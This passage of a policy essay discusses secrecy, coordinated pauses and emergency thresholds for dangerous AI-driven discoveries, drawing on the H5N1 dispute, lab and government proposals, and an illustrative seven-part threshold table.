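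The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred this secrecy in 1942, when he noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He then wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build a bomb.

Withholding results therefore worked best when the few people who could make the discovery knew one another and shared a reason to keep quiet. In 1939, one team's refusal to withhold its results was enough to defeat the effort. Only a handful of companies have the leading AI models, which makes an agreement possible, but other developers are only months behind them in some fields. Secrecy is likely to provide only months to prepare a defence, and the people preparing it also have to avoid revealing the discovery through their actions.

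A different problem arose in a dispute over bird flu, when nobody had a good way to share sensitive information with everyone who needed it and no one else. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a board that advises the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the work without the details needed to repeat it. Other scientists objected that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

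In March 2012, the board changed its mind after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both appeared in full by the end of June. The experts had seen the same evidence and still disagreed, and they could disagree in the same way over any threshold that depends on their judgement. The board had become involved only after the teams had finished the experiments and written their papers. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. They had set an end date without specifying what governments and laboratories had to do before the work resumed.

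Secrecy slows defence more when the defenders need the details. Organisations could switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing which algorithm was weak, but people developing a vaccine or a detector for a new weapon would need to know much more. Whoever sets a threshold should therefore choose in advance some trusted defenders to receive the details, as Anthropic did with its partners when it found thousands of software flaws.

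### Slowing down together

In its June proposal, Anthropic wrote that if a system existed to verify a slowdown, it expected to slow or pause when other leading developers did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and no such system exists. Anthropic points out that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that the chips used for them have many other uses. Countries have verified arms agreements before, such as the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

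OpenAI also called for an international watchdog in June, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In late July, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for an international effort and focused specifically on automated AI development. The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind.

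The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this was wise, because people who disagree about whether the time has come can still agree to prepare. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction, thinks the letter understates the danger. He compares it to engineers discussing how a bridge could improve commutes while experts argue about whether it will collapse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four of his colleagues, including Scher and Abecassis, goes much further. It proposes that countries halt dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe applications.

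In September, a group of state lawmakers asked the leading developers to negotiate a framework themselves and let third parties verify it, according to a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

The Paris Call of 9 November covers more of the practical parts of an emergency response. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to having ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories also want fast alerts about serious incidents and other "material precursor signals of serious harm". A dangerous discovery that nobody has yet used could count as such a signal. But the text doesn't specify what would trigger a shutdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*,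 reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the agreement is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The main objection to a slowdown is that rivals would continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses. The technology analyst Rob Enderle, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), considers a global pause practically impossible because no superpower would accept the economic and military disadvantage. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even among American companies.

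This objection is strong against a pause in all AI development but weaker against a pause limited to one scientific field. If a model found a cheap way to enrich uranium, governments could ask every leading developer to block work on enrichment for 90 days. Few of the developers' customers enrich uranium, so the companies would lose little revenue and have little reason to cheat. Governments would be much harder to persuade to stop work on a discovery with military value. AI research would be the hardest to stop, since it is the companies' main business, and it is also the subject of the employees' letter.

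A joint pause also conflicts with secrecy. A company that asked its competitors to stop would face the problem Bostrom describes for Szilard, because they could work out where to look from even a vague reason. A government office that could examine the evidence in secret might ask all the companies to stop work in several fields, without saying which field contained the discovery. The companies would have to trust that office, and it would need the authority to see their results.

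Another objection is that companies judge themselves when their own profits are at stake. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that a freeze would help Anthropic keep its lead in selling AI to businesses. David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, has accused the company of using fear to encourage rules that would hurt its competitors. A company can also gain by not declaring an emergency. Even the outside literature has ties to the industry. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These conflicts don't show that the proposals are wrong, but they are a good reason to give the decision to people who gain nothing either way.

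### A threshold written out in full

The table gives one way to fill in the seven parts. The numbers are illustrative, and a government or developer would have to choose its own.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Ability | Finding a new way to cause mass harm, or to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, for which no defence is in place |
| Level | A result that ten leading specialists with the AI tools of 2023 would probably need two years to reach |
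| Test | A national laboratory gives the model secret or unpublished problems of known difficulty, and outside specialists review any real result that worries staff |
| Safety margin | The alarm goes off when the model can do about eight months of the specialists' work |
| Who decides | A panel from outside the company, any two of whose members can start a 72-hour hold, while a longer response needs a majority |
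| Response | During the hold, the company stops work in that field, restricts access to the result and tells the government the same day. If the panel confirms the danger, the company halts further training, and the government briefs defenders and asks other developers to pause work in that field |
| Ending the alarm | The panel ends the response when new evidence shows the alarm was false or when a defence is in place. It must publish a decision every 90 days on whether to continue |

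The wording combines two of the candidate tests. The secret problems measure whether a model can replace scarce experts, ideally before it finds anything dangerous. The review of real results covers inventions that nobody thought to test for. Solving a famous problem or speeding up a field would not meet the threshold, but either could prompt the laboratory to run its tests sooner.

Under these rules, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's October proofs would probably not have interrupted anyone's work. The cryptographic weaknesses would probably have led to a hold, since staff at both companies were worried enough to tell the government. The panel might have disagreed about whether the weaknesses offered a decisive advantage, and whether a replacement that many organisations had not yet installed counted as a defence. A 72-hour hold would have given the panel time to consult the people who found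 the weaknesses and the agencies responsible for the affected systems.

The panel could still miss a discovery if nobody at the company recognised it. To reduce that risk, the company could have a separate AI system screen results for possible military uses and send anything doubtful to a specialist. That would produce many false alarms, but checking one might take a specialist an afternoon, which is far less disruptive than halting training.
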